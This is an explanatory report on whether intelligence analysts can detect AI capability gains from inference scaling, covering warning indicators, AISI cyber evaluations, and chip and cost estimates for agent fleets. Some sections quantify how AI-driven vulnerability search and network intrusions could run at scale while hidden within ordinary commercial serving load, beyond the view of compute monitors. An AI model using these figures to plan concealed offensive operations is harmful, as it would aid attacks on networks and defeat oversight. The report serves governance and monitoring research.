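# Can outsiders detect AI capability gains that come from more inference compute?

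## Test-time scaling and the training runs analysts watch

Test-time scaling, also called inference scaling, means improving an AI model's performance by using more computing power on each task, without changing the model itself. OpenAI drew wide attention to the practice in September 2024 with a model called o1. Test-time scaling makes it harder to track a foreign country's AI progress from outside. Analysts had mostly settled on watching for the training of large new models, because it ties up many chips in one place for a long time. Gains from test-time scaling may involve no such training, and specialists disagree about whether outsiders could detect them in some other way.

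### Training and inference

These models are neural networks, in practice very large collections of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets the weights, usually once per model, on many chips working in step. Inference is running the finished model, without changing its weights, to produce text from input text. The model produces one token at a time, each a little shorter than an English word on average, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one.

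The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Engineers rate chips in FLOP per second. To add up different chips, analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Serving all of its users takes many more. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that inference already took up the majority of all AI compute, since popular services have to answer billions of users. It cited an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. So well before o1, most of the world's AI chips were used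 for serving load, the inference a company runs to answer its customers.

### What o1 showed

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, to train o1 to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Generating these steps takes compute, as generating any tokens does. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), plotted accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, against the compute used for reinforcement learning and, in a second chart, against the compute used at answer time. Accuracy rose with compute in both charts, but the compute scale was logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the compute used.

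On the 2024 exam, OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. It reached 83% when OpenAI ran it 64 times on each problem and took the most common answer, and 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 answers per problem and used a learned scoring function to choose among them. The rise from 12% to 74% reflects both o1's extra training and its longer reasoning. The rise from 74% to 83% came only from running the same weights more times and counting the answers.

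A second result deserves less weight. A version of o1 with further programming training attempted the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem. Allowed 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, above the gold-medal line. But the contest's own grader identified the correct program among the submissions, and an operator without a grader would have had to find it some other way. Some strategic uses of inference, meaning uses that matter to national security such as cyber operations, codebreaking or automated AI research, do offer a similar way to check answers. A codebreaker, for example, can test whether a key decrypts the message.

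### Inference at deployment and inference during training

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that the consequences of inference scaling depend on whether the extra inference happens during training or at deployment. The distinction first appeared in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and again, revised, in Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, then refine it in post-training, then deploy it. Inference at deployment uses extra compute on the task at hand and leaves the weights unchanged. Inference during training uses compute to produce data or practice attempts, which the developer then uses to train a model.

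AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the company DeepMind, is Ord's example of inference during training, but it also illustrates inference at deployment. DeepMind started with a network whose weights were random. To choose each move, the program ran the network thousands of times while searching through possible continuations, which produced better moves than the network's immediate guess. After 25,000 games of self-play, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, then repeated the cycle with the improved network. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. With the search switched off, the final network still rated 3,055, about professional level. Inference during training had produced this improvement from random play to 3,055, which was stored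 in the weights. Inference at deployment added the other 2,130 points, which the program had only when it ran the search.

An operator can also concentrate inference compute on chosen tasks during deployment. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times as much compute on a hard mathematics problem as on an easy one, and considers factors as high as 100,000 for a small number of important tasks. With a fixed stock of chips, an operator that uses 100 times as much compute per task can run only one hundredth as many tasks at a time.

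Gains from inference during training don't add such a price to each use of the model. Ord has a different worry about them, that a company could make its best model much more capable and keep it in-house without anyone outside knowing. When Ord wrote, it was unclear how far developers had taken this approach. Reports suggested that OpenAI had used many runs of o1 to make training data for its successor, o3, and that xAI had used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. Ord had not seen any laboratory make the full repeated cycle of AlphaGo Zero work for language models.

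### What a warning indicator is

Intelligence services have long had terms for watching an adversary prepare to act. Much of what is public about them comes from Cynthia Grabo, an American analyst who specialised in warning for about thirty years. Grabo's classified textbook of the early 1970s was published in shortened form as *Anticipating Surprise* (2002). *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo's 1987 monograph, defines strategic warning as a judgment issued early enough for decision-makers to take countermeasures. Tactical warning comes when the attack is under way or the forces can no longer be called back.

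An indicator is a preparatory step that analysts expect an adversary to take, or think it might take, and that they list in advance. An indication is information that the step is actually happening. For example, "calls up reservists" can stay on an indicator list for twenty years before a report of a call-up in a border district provides an indication. American agencies began compiling such lists around 1948 to watch the Soviet Union, using general logic, what they knew of the country's doctrine and its behavior in its last crisis. For a sudden gain in AI capability, there is hardly any doctrine or past crisis to consult, so analysts have to rely on logic.

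Grabo offers two ways to tell a strong indicator from a weak one. The first is cost, since states do not ordinarily pay for a great build-up of force unless they expect to use it. She regarded an extraordinary build-up as often the best single indication of intent. The second is how rarely the step has occurred in peacetime without war following. By that test, full national mobilisation is a very strong indicator and an angry broadcast is a weak one.

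She wrote that mechanically ticking off items on the lists had never produced warning and never would. Even in a major crisis, only a fraction of the listed steps occur, and collectors can expect to see fewer still. She also told analysts to avoid the phrase "we have no evidence that" when they had little chance of getting the evidence, advice that applies well to activity inside a foreign data centre. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends using AI indicators to structure continuing assessment rather than to trigger automatic responses.

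### Why the training run looked like a good one

A large training run does well on Grabo's tests. It is expensive, with the same 2026 paper putting frontier runs at 100 million to 1 billion dollars. It is also rare. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the period when training compute largely determined capability as one in which a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations. The run is concentrated because the chips have to exchange results constantly, which favours putting thousands of them in one large data centre with a heavy power supply. A run lasts weeks or months, and nobody can use the finished model until it ends, so noticing the run early gives an observer some time to prepare, which makes the warning strategic.

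Proposals for monitoring AI development followed from these facts. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a scheme for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights for inspectors, and governments would track the chip supply so that no one could build up an unrecorded stock. Legislators also tied legal thresholds to training compute, which test-time scaling complicates. For intelligence services without inspectors, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggested tracking how much energy Chinese data centres draw from the grid and how far chip smuggling undercuts export controls, and keeping lists of the most important Chinese AI organisations and researchers. These suggestions were meant partly to prevent false alarms. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that they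 had rushed because of wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress, and the paper argues that Western observers have at times overestimated Chinese AI as well.

Test-time scaling removes most of what made the indicator useful. Once the weights exist, an operator can immediately raise the inference budget for a task on chips that are already installed and running, so there is no new building to photograph and no wait of several months. The work can also be spread across sites, because separate tasks, or separate attempts at one task, require little data to pass between them. Ord concludes that governments will find it harder to track frontier models by watching the largest data centres. In Grabo's terms, the build-up has already happened, openly and for commercial reasons, and the remaining step is a routine data-centre operation.

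*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that workload classification, a form of technical monitoring, can currently tell training from inference by their computational signatures, but may lose that ability as the two grow more alike. Detecting a hidden strategic use of inference is harder, because an analyst has to tell one kind of inference from another.

### Capacity, use and capability

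"Detecting inference scaling" can mean finding out any of three things. The first is how much inference capacity an operator has, which depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are, and how much of the day they are free. The second is what the operator uses that capacity for. The third is the resulting capability, meaning what the system can do with the budget it gets.

Knowing a rival's computing capacity, how it uses that capacity, or what its AI can do does not settle the other two questions. A country could own an enormous stock of chips and use nearly all of them to run chatbots. A defector could reveal the purpose of a laboratory's secret project that has produced only mediocre results. The evidence also differs. Capacity depends on hardware and electricity. Use depends on what the hardware is processing, which may look the same from outside whether the tokens are customer emails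 or attempts to break into a network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that outsiders may fairly easily gauge the capability of a deployed system by testing it or looking at its economic effects, but for secret projects it turns to spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews. An agency might thus learn that a rival has a startling new capability without knowing whether it came from a new model or from a hundred times more inference on an old one.

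What connects the three is the compute footprint of a given use, meaning the chips, power and time it needs.

### Trace or no trace

Some researchers argue that computation on a scale that matters cannot stay hidden. Sastry and colleagues call compute detectable because training and large-scale deployment both often need thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power. Barnett extends this argument to test-time scaling. If dangerous amounts of it take significant compute, it may be feasible only on large clusters, and the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres. Barnett has in mind a treaty under which monitors already watch those clusters. A foreign analyst has much less to work with, but would still benefit from having a short list of sites.

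The opposing view is that outsiders can't distinguish a strategic use of inference compute from the ordinary serving load. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of training to inference compute of about 1 to 4, expects inference's share to grow, and warns that central overseers will see less of the computation as it spreads out. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. Those mechanisms were meant for regulators, who can usually compel some cooperation, which an analyst abroad can't do.

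The two views are closer than they sound, and Barnett allows for both, granting that inference scaling might also require monitoring inference directly. Suppose a company's chips can handle a million ordinary tasks at once. An operator can use 1% of them to run 100 special tasks, each with 100 times the usual compute, while the other 99% keep serving customers. If the special work needs 40% of the chips, customers will notice before analysts do, unless that many chips were idle. The dispute is therefore largely about how much compute the uses that matter require, how many chips the company has, and how much its ordinary load varies from day to day.

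## How extra inference compute raises capability, and where the gains stop

The compute a strategic use requires depends on how much an operator gains from each additional unit, which varies widely with the task and the method. An operator can let the model reason for longer before it answers, run it many times on the same problem, or run it as an agent that works with tools for hours.

### Longer reasoning

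A language model does a similar amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to answer a hard question immediately, it can use only a few tokens' worth of computation to find the answer. Writing out intermediate steps first gives it more computation, and the text of each step becomes part of the input for the next. The model can work out a partial result, use it later, and go back when two results conflict. OpenAI trained o1 to work this way, and some developers now offer low, medium and high effort settings that control how long a model reasons.

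Ord suggests in an essay for Forethought that extra inference helps most on tasks that take people a long time and methodical reasoning. Longer reasoning helps less when a model lacks a fact it needs.

### Many attempts at one problem

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so running a model twice on the same problem gives two different attempts. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of solving the problem. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

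If a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is p = 0.001, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution, because the probability of 1,000 failures in a row is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. With 5,000 attempts the chance is 99%. For any small p, about 1/p attempts give the same 63%, so a problem with a tenth of the success rate takes ten times as many attempts. The attempts can all run at once on separate chips, so the operator need not wait longer than for a single attempt.

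Success across a set of problems rises far more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined records of repeated attempts to solve 128 mathematics problems and to get models to answer 159 harmful requests. Each problem followed the formula, but the average usually followed a power law because a few problems with a tiny p remained unsolved long after the others were solved. With an exponent of 0.3, for example, halving the share of unsolved problems takes ten times as many attempts.

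Correlated failures cause a related error. Suppose a model averages one success per thousand attempts across a hundred problems. If p is 0.001 for every problem, 1,000 attempts at each will solve about 63 of them. If p is instead 0.01 for ten problems and zero for the other ninety, the average is the same, but no number of attempts will solve more than ten. Failures are then correlated, meaning that one failed attempt at a problem makes the next more likely to fail. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula, applied to an average success rate, gives only an upper limit whenever problems differ in difficulty.

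They also ran five separate sessions of 256 attempts at each of 500 problems and found almost no dependence between repeated attempts at the same problem. So the formula works for a single problem if the operator knows p, but an operator rarely knows p for a problem nobody has solved. After 1,000 failures, an operator can't tell whether a problem would take 10,000 attempts or is impossible.

### Recognising the right answer

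The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct. The operator must then identify a correct one, as with o1's programming submissions. A proof-checking program can verify a formal proof. The operator can run tests on code, though a wrong program sometimes passes them. For an attempt to break into a computer, the operator can check whether it gained access. In such cases the operator can check every attempt automatically and stop at the first success.

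Without a check of this kind, the usual method is to take the most common answer. Bay and Yearick measured how much accuracy this loses, using records of a Llama model with a billion weights attempting competition mathematics problems 256 times each. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. Voting was already close to that level after about 64 attempts. Further attempts only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often, so when that answer is wrong, the vote becomes more reliably wrong. The model was weak, so these percentages don't show how current systems would perform, but voting has the same limit for any model.

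Using several different models as voters may help less than expected. Bay and Yearick cite a study in which nine models acted as judges, and their errors overlapped so much that they were worth about two independent votes.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. They let each model submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they told it whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, resubmission added 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. Even the 9-point gain overstates the models' ability, because the scoring counted a question as solved if any submission was right. On difficult mathematics and command-line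 tasks, the feedback made no statistically clear difference, perhaps because the models could run code to test their own work.

A foreign analyst can narrow the list of strategic uses that large numbers of attempts could transform to those where the operator can check the results. A thousand attempts at finding a flaw in a piece of software may well turn up one that works, and the operator can test each of them. An operator who generates a thousand assessments of a rival leader's intentions has no comparable way to tell which is right.

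### Agents

An agent works in a loop. A surrounding program, called a harness, gives the model the task and some tools. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to choose its next step. This way it can correct a mistake instead of starting again. Some agents also start copies of themselves, called subagents, to work on several parts of the job at the same time.

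The record of commands and outputs eventually outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Harnesses handle this with compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of the record with a summary. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, this happened whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. The model also processes the accumulated record at every step, and testers usually count that input towards the token budget, so an agent that has used 100 million tokens has written far fewer.

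The harness affects how much an agent gets out of a given budget. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two harnesses running the same OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out by typing commands. With the standard time limits, OpenAI's Codex scored much higher than a simpler harness called Terminus-2. With limits up to 32 times as long, most of the difference disappeared, so much of what looked like greater capability was speed.

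*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure whether one long session does better than several fresh ones on open-ended problems, where a solution can always be improved. It uses Elo ratings to compare the best solutions found with different budgets. If one operator makes ten independent attempts for every one that another makes, and every attempt is equally likely to be the best, the first operator will have the best solution in ten cases out of eleven. Those ten-to-one odds correspond to a lead of 400 Elo points. Independent attempts therefore gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the problem, and a long session is worth continuing only if the agent improves faster than that.

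Four coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, worked on fourteen such problems for up to 100 million tokens per session and were all still improving at the end. Several beat the 400-point rate early on, but on the combined results all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. On a problem about packing shapes into a small space, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three parallel sessions. The best result rated 264 points above that of one long session, enough to win about 82% of comparisons, and 355 points above that of ten short sessions. In a programming contest with records of human entries, two agents levelled off while the best contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that people keep learning about a problem in a way the agents don't.

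### Performance against token budget

The clearest measurements for a strategic use come from AISI's tests of cyber skills. Many of these are capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a test system to obtain a hidden piece of text. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, agents had up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Their success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks took between 10 and 50 million tokens to solve. An average run at the 50-million-token limit cost around 10 dollars, and the most expensive cost less than 60. The research group Epoch AI notes that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly.

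In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* expressed the effect as an 80% time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 2-hour one because it probably rests on extrapolation. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more.

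AISI also found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose with the time a person would need. Its estimates are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These are very rough. From a minute to an hour they rise about 1,000 times, but AISI's fitted curve, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1, would give a rise of at most 60 times.

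Results outside cyber vary much more. McFadyen and colleagues extended the budgets of five other benchmarks well beyond what testers usually allow and averaged the gains over six models. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because some budgets were extended much further than others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
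|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

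Terminal-Bench's budget was extended only slightly, so its small gain is weak evidence that little improvement remains. HealthBench is flat, since it gained almost nothing from a budget more than 600 times as large. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only twelve problems and the gain varied a great deal between models.

### When a smooth curve looks like a jump

All of these curves are averages over many tasks. On a single task, the change is much more abrupt. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an operator needs about 105 attempts for a 10% chance of solving the task and about 2,300 for a 90% chance. A 22-fold increase in budget therefore takes the operator from probably failing the task to probably solving it, and this factor is about the same whenever the chance per attempt is small. The tasks in a benchmark make this transition at very different budgets,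 so the average score climbs smoothly. AISI explains its own curves this way, with each larger budget reaching another group of tasks.

Success on long agent tasks can depend even more sharply on the token budget, since an agent that runs out of tokens before the last step fails. One of AISI's tests, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. As the budget rises, agents complete more of the steps on average, but no model that AISI tested finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI reported that by May 2026, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The simulated network had no active defenders and the agent started with access to it, so these rates would probably be lower against a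 real target.

The same progress can therefore look gradual to the operator and sudden to outsiders. The operator can watch its agents get through 10 steps of an attack, then 20, then 30, while outsiders learn only of the completed attack, which may have required no more than tripling the compute budget.

### Trading training for inference

If extra inference raises capability, it can make up for a smaller training run. Villalobos and Atkinson studied this trade-off in 2023, before o1 and later reasoning models. Their estimates, reproduced in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, vary by method. With repeated attempts at tasks whose answers are easy to check, an operator could save up to three orders of magnitude of training compute by using six more orders of inference. When answers were hard to check, the operator could save at most one order, by using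 1.45 more orders of inference. Tree search, the method AlphaGo Zero used, could save up to 1.6 orders of training compute for about the same increase in inference. As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to save around one order of training compute for somewhat more than one order of inference. Epoch AI adds that the trade-off holds only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

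Ord's essay for Forethought gives a similar rule, in which increasing inference compute by one order of magnitude is equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. Matching a tenfold increase in pre-training compute therefore takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated the trade-off between training compute and inference compute from newer models. The data combine estimates of each model's training compute with public test results from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, which include the tokens each model used. For each of four benchmarks, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into bands by training compute and tokens, then averaged the ten best scores in each band. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one group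 of models needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while a group trained with about ten times as much compute needed 111,300.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes from this that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. The token counts don't match that figure, because 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25. If the counts are right, inference is a somewhat better substitute for training than the published figure implies.

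Both numbers are approximate. Each training band spans a factor of about three, so models in bands nominally ten times apart could differ in training compute by anywhere from 3 to 30 times. The training figures for most closed models are also estimates. The groups contain models from different dates, and newer models tend to score higher with the same number of tokens. Token counts don't measure compute directly, because a model with more training compute is often larger, and a larger model needs more computation for each token. If the more heavily trained group needed three times as much computation per token, the other group would be using 14 times as many tokens but less than five times as much compute.

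The exchange between training and inference compute also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the second trained with about nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of tool use, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more on the harder benchmarks, so extra inference may be a poor substitute for training on the tasks where a weaker model most needs help. The comparison used only two effort settings per model. It also left out repeated sampling with a check, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the widest range of exchange.

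### Are the plateaus moving outward?

In a piece Forethought published in early 2025, Ord observed that many techniques stopped improving at some point no matter how much inference was added, but that laboratories were quickly finding ways past these limits. Cyber results from 2026 support his claim that the limits were being overcome. AISI reports that until recently many models stopped improving early on cyber tasks because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors. Frontier models since November 2025 have benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues analysed on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. In May, AISI expected performance on its simulated attacks to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

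Other fields show signs of the same movement. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of McFadyen and colleagues' six models levelled off earlier than the later ones generally did. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens used to reach the best score grew over time on most of the benchmarks, though returns still diminished in every period. AISI reports that, in a test where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't.

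The movement doesn't appear on every benchmark. All six models, regardless of age, levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern by model age, and AISI cautions that results from METR, another evaluator, suggest the cyber findings may not hold for all software work. Some plateaus also reflect the test more than the model. A harness that handles long records badly can stop an agent early. Claude Mythos Preview levelled off on The Last Ones after completing most of the steps, which left it little room to improve.

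Where the limits have moved, newer models mainly solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. In four of the six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues compared, newer models also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. A particular cyber attack may therefore need less compute from one model to the next, even as operators find uses for compute that would have been wasted on earlier models.

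## How many chips strategically important uses of AI need

The number of chips needed to process a given number of tokens depends on how many tokens each chip can handle per second. This rate varies a great deal, because reading and writing make different demands on a chip, and both are slower when the text is long. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the calculation for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, running on every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025. There are about 3.4 million of these Blackwell-generation chips, with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumes that they are all installed in racks that each link 72 chips into one machine, which makes about 48,000 racks.

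### Prefill and decode

Inference has two stages. In prefill the model reads the input, and in decode it writes the output. Both stages require arithmetic and moving data out of memory. Chips can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so whichever takes longer determines how long the stage takes.

Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Each weight used requires one multiplication and one addition, so the weights account for 64 billion FLOP per token. The rest of the arithmetic is attention, the step in which the model compares a token with the text before it. Attention takes more arithmetic per token as that text gets longer, so doubling the length of an input roughly quadruples the attention arithmetic needed to process it.

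The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so fetching all the weights once takes about 0.9 milliseconds.

In prefill, the whole input is available from the start, so the chips can process its tokens in parallel and fetch the weights once for all of them. An input of 8,000 tokens needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic. A batch of 100 such requests therefore needs about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic but only about 1 millisecond of data movement, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill.

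In decode, each token depends on the one before, so the chips have to fetch the weights again for every token. For 1,000 tokens, the fetching takes 868 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about half a millisecond per request. Operators batch requests so that each fetch can advance every request in the batch by one token. But each request also has its own KV cache, which stores intermediate results for its text so far, and the chips must read that cache at every step too. With 8,500 tokens of text, the cache is about 280 megabytes, and batching doesn't reduce the amount that must be read for each request. So the limit in decode is usually memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read data from memory.

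Operators can fill the idle arithmetic units by starting to read the next batch while the current one is still writing. For a batch of B requests, each with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, Epoch AI's formula is then

time = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds.

With 100 requests, the batch takes 919 milliseconds and the rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second. The two terms are equal at about 870 requests, when the rack generates about 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond that point, a bigger batch slows each user down without increasing the rack's total output.

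A rack reserved for 100 agents would thus produce about a sixth of what it could. An operator can avoid this waste by batching the agents' requests with customers' requests, so an ordinary commercial service is the cheapest place to run a small strategic use.

Real racks fall short of these figures. Epoch AI calibrated the model against 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture, and estimated that chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. At those rates, a GB200 rack would produce about 400,000 output tokens a second on short requests. The fastest tests used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the per-rack figures are extrapolations.

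### Ten thousand agents

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agents nonstop, each writing 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI treats as about the slowest speed that users accept. Together the agents write 350,000 tokens a second. The first two columns below give Epoch AI's settings and totals, and the other two follow by division.

| Input tokens per 1,000 written | Output of all 48,000 racks (tokens per second) | Output of one rack | Racks for 10,000 agents |
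|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 417,000 | 0.8 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 2.8 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10,400 | 34 |

Making the input 16 times longer cuts the output by a factor of 40, mostly because of attention. With the longest input, the agents need 34 racks, or about 2,400 chips, which is 0.07% of the total. Epoch AI gives no figure for power. If a rack draws 120 to 140 kilowatts at full load, 34 racks draw 4 to 5 megawatts before cooling.

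The best models cost more to run than Kimi K2.6. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi, while Anthropic charges $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). If the whole difference reflected chip time, the agents would need 340 of the racks (0.7%) and 41 to 48 megawatts. Some of the difference is surely profit, so a factor of ten probably overstates the chips needed.

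Other simplifications make the footprint look too large. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that the model rereads its entire input for every 1,000 tokens it writes, but an agent can keep its KV cache and read only what is new. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on research problems in physics. In the runs with web access, 92% of the input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came from the cache. Agents also spend time waiting for commands to finish. A team of 1,000 agents that Anthropic ran in 2026 averaged about 19 tokens a second each.

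Agents also need ordinary computers to run their commands. Chandra and colleagues gave each task two virtual processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. At that rate, 10,000 agents would need 20,000 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of memory, which is a large but not unusual order for a cloud provider.

### Software flaws and intrusions

Searching for flaws in software is among the better documented strategic uses. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) analysed 200 attempts by AI agents to find an input that crashes a real open-source program. The agents had up to two hours and knew where in the program to start, but not what was wrong with it. They used 776.6 million tokens in total, or about 3.9 million per attempt, and most of these were tokens they read rather than wrote. A set of ten tasks cost between $8.58 and $58.22.

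Spending more did not reliably help. Two of the harnesses ran the same DeepSeek model. One found a crash in each of the ten programs for $8.58, while the other found a crash in only five for $49.34, about eleven times as much per success. An outsider who knows an operator's model and budget could therefore still misjudge its results by an order of magnitude.

These were benchmark tasks in which a flaw was known to exist, and a crash is only the first step towards a usable attack. Searching whole projects costs more. *Antaeus* (2026) reports about 27 dollars for each vulnerability its system detected across 35 code repositories, compared with nearly 58 dollars for a general-purpose agent. In *OpenAnt* (2026), searching eight projects cost 1,461 dollars. The system first discarded functions that an attacker couldn't reach, and the paper estimates that analysing every function would have cost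 about 23,700 dollars.

All of this takes few chips compared with a fleet. If an operator made 100,000 attempts a day of the average size in Lu and Chen's data, one to three racks running a model like Kimi K2.6 would be enough, depending on whether the agents read 25 or 128 tokens for each one they write.

Intrusions need longer runs. When AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack, one commentator priced an attempt at $12,500. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* explains that this was an upper limit, because it charged every token at the model's output price of $125 per million. AISI later reported that a run of that length with a Claude Opus model cost roughly $85. Opus is a different model, but much of the gap arises because agents mostly reread their own records, and providers can charge as little as a tenth of the normal input price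 for cached text.

If such an agent reads 128 tokens for each one it writes, 100 million tokens include about 775,000 of output, which take six hours to write at 35 tokens a second. Running 10,000 intrusions at once would then take as many chips as the 10,000 agents above, which is 34 racks for a model like Kimi K2.6 and up to 340 for one that needs more compute. The intrusions would cost about 850,000 dollars at AISI's price. A state that wanted to attack 10,000 networks in a day would probably run short of ways to break in, and of people to use what it stole, before it ran short of chips.

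### Mathematics and science

Anthropic has disclosed enough about one mathematical project to estimate how much compute it used. In September 2026 it published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of agents and one researcher produced it in 11 days, using roughly 6 billion output tokens, according to Martin (2026) in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. In November a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them, using a third as many output tokens.

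Two billion tokens in 28.7 hours is about 19,400 tokens a second. At the longest context setting, a model like Kimi K2.6 would need about two racks to sustain that rate, or 19 with the tenfold allowance. At Fable 5.2's list price, the output would cost about $80,000, plus the cost of the input. The comparison with September somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage, because the November agents started with 47 proved lemmas from the earlier project.

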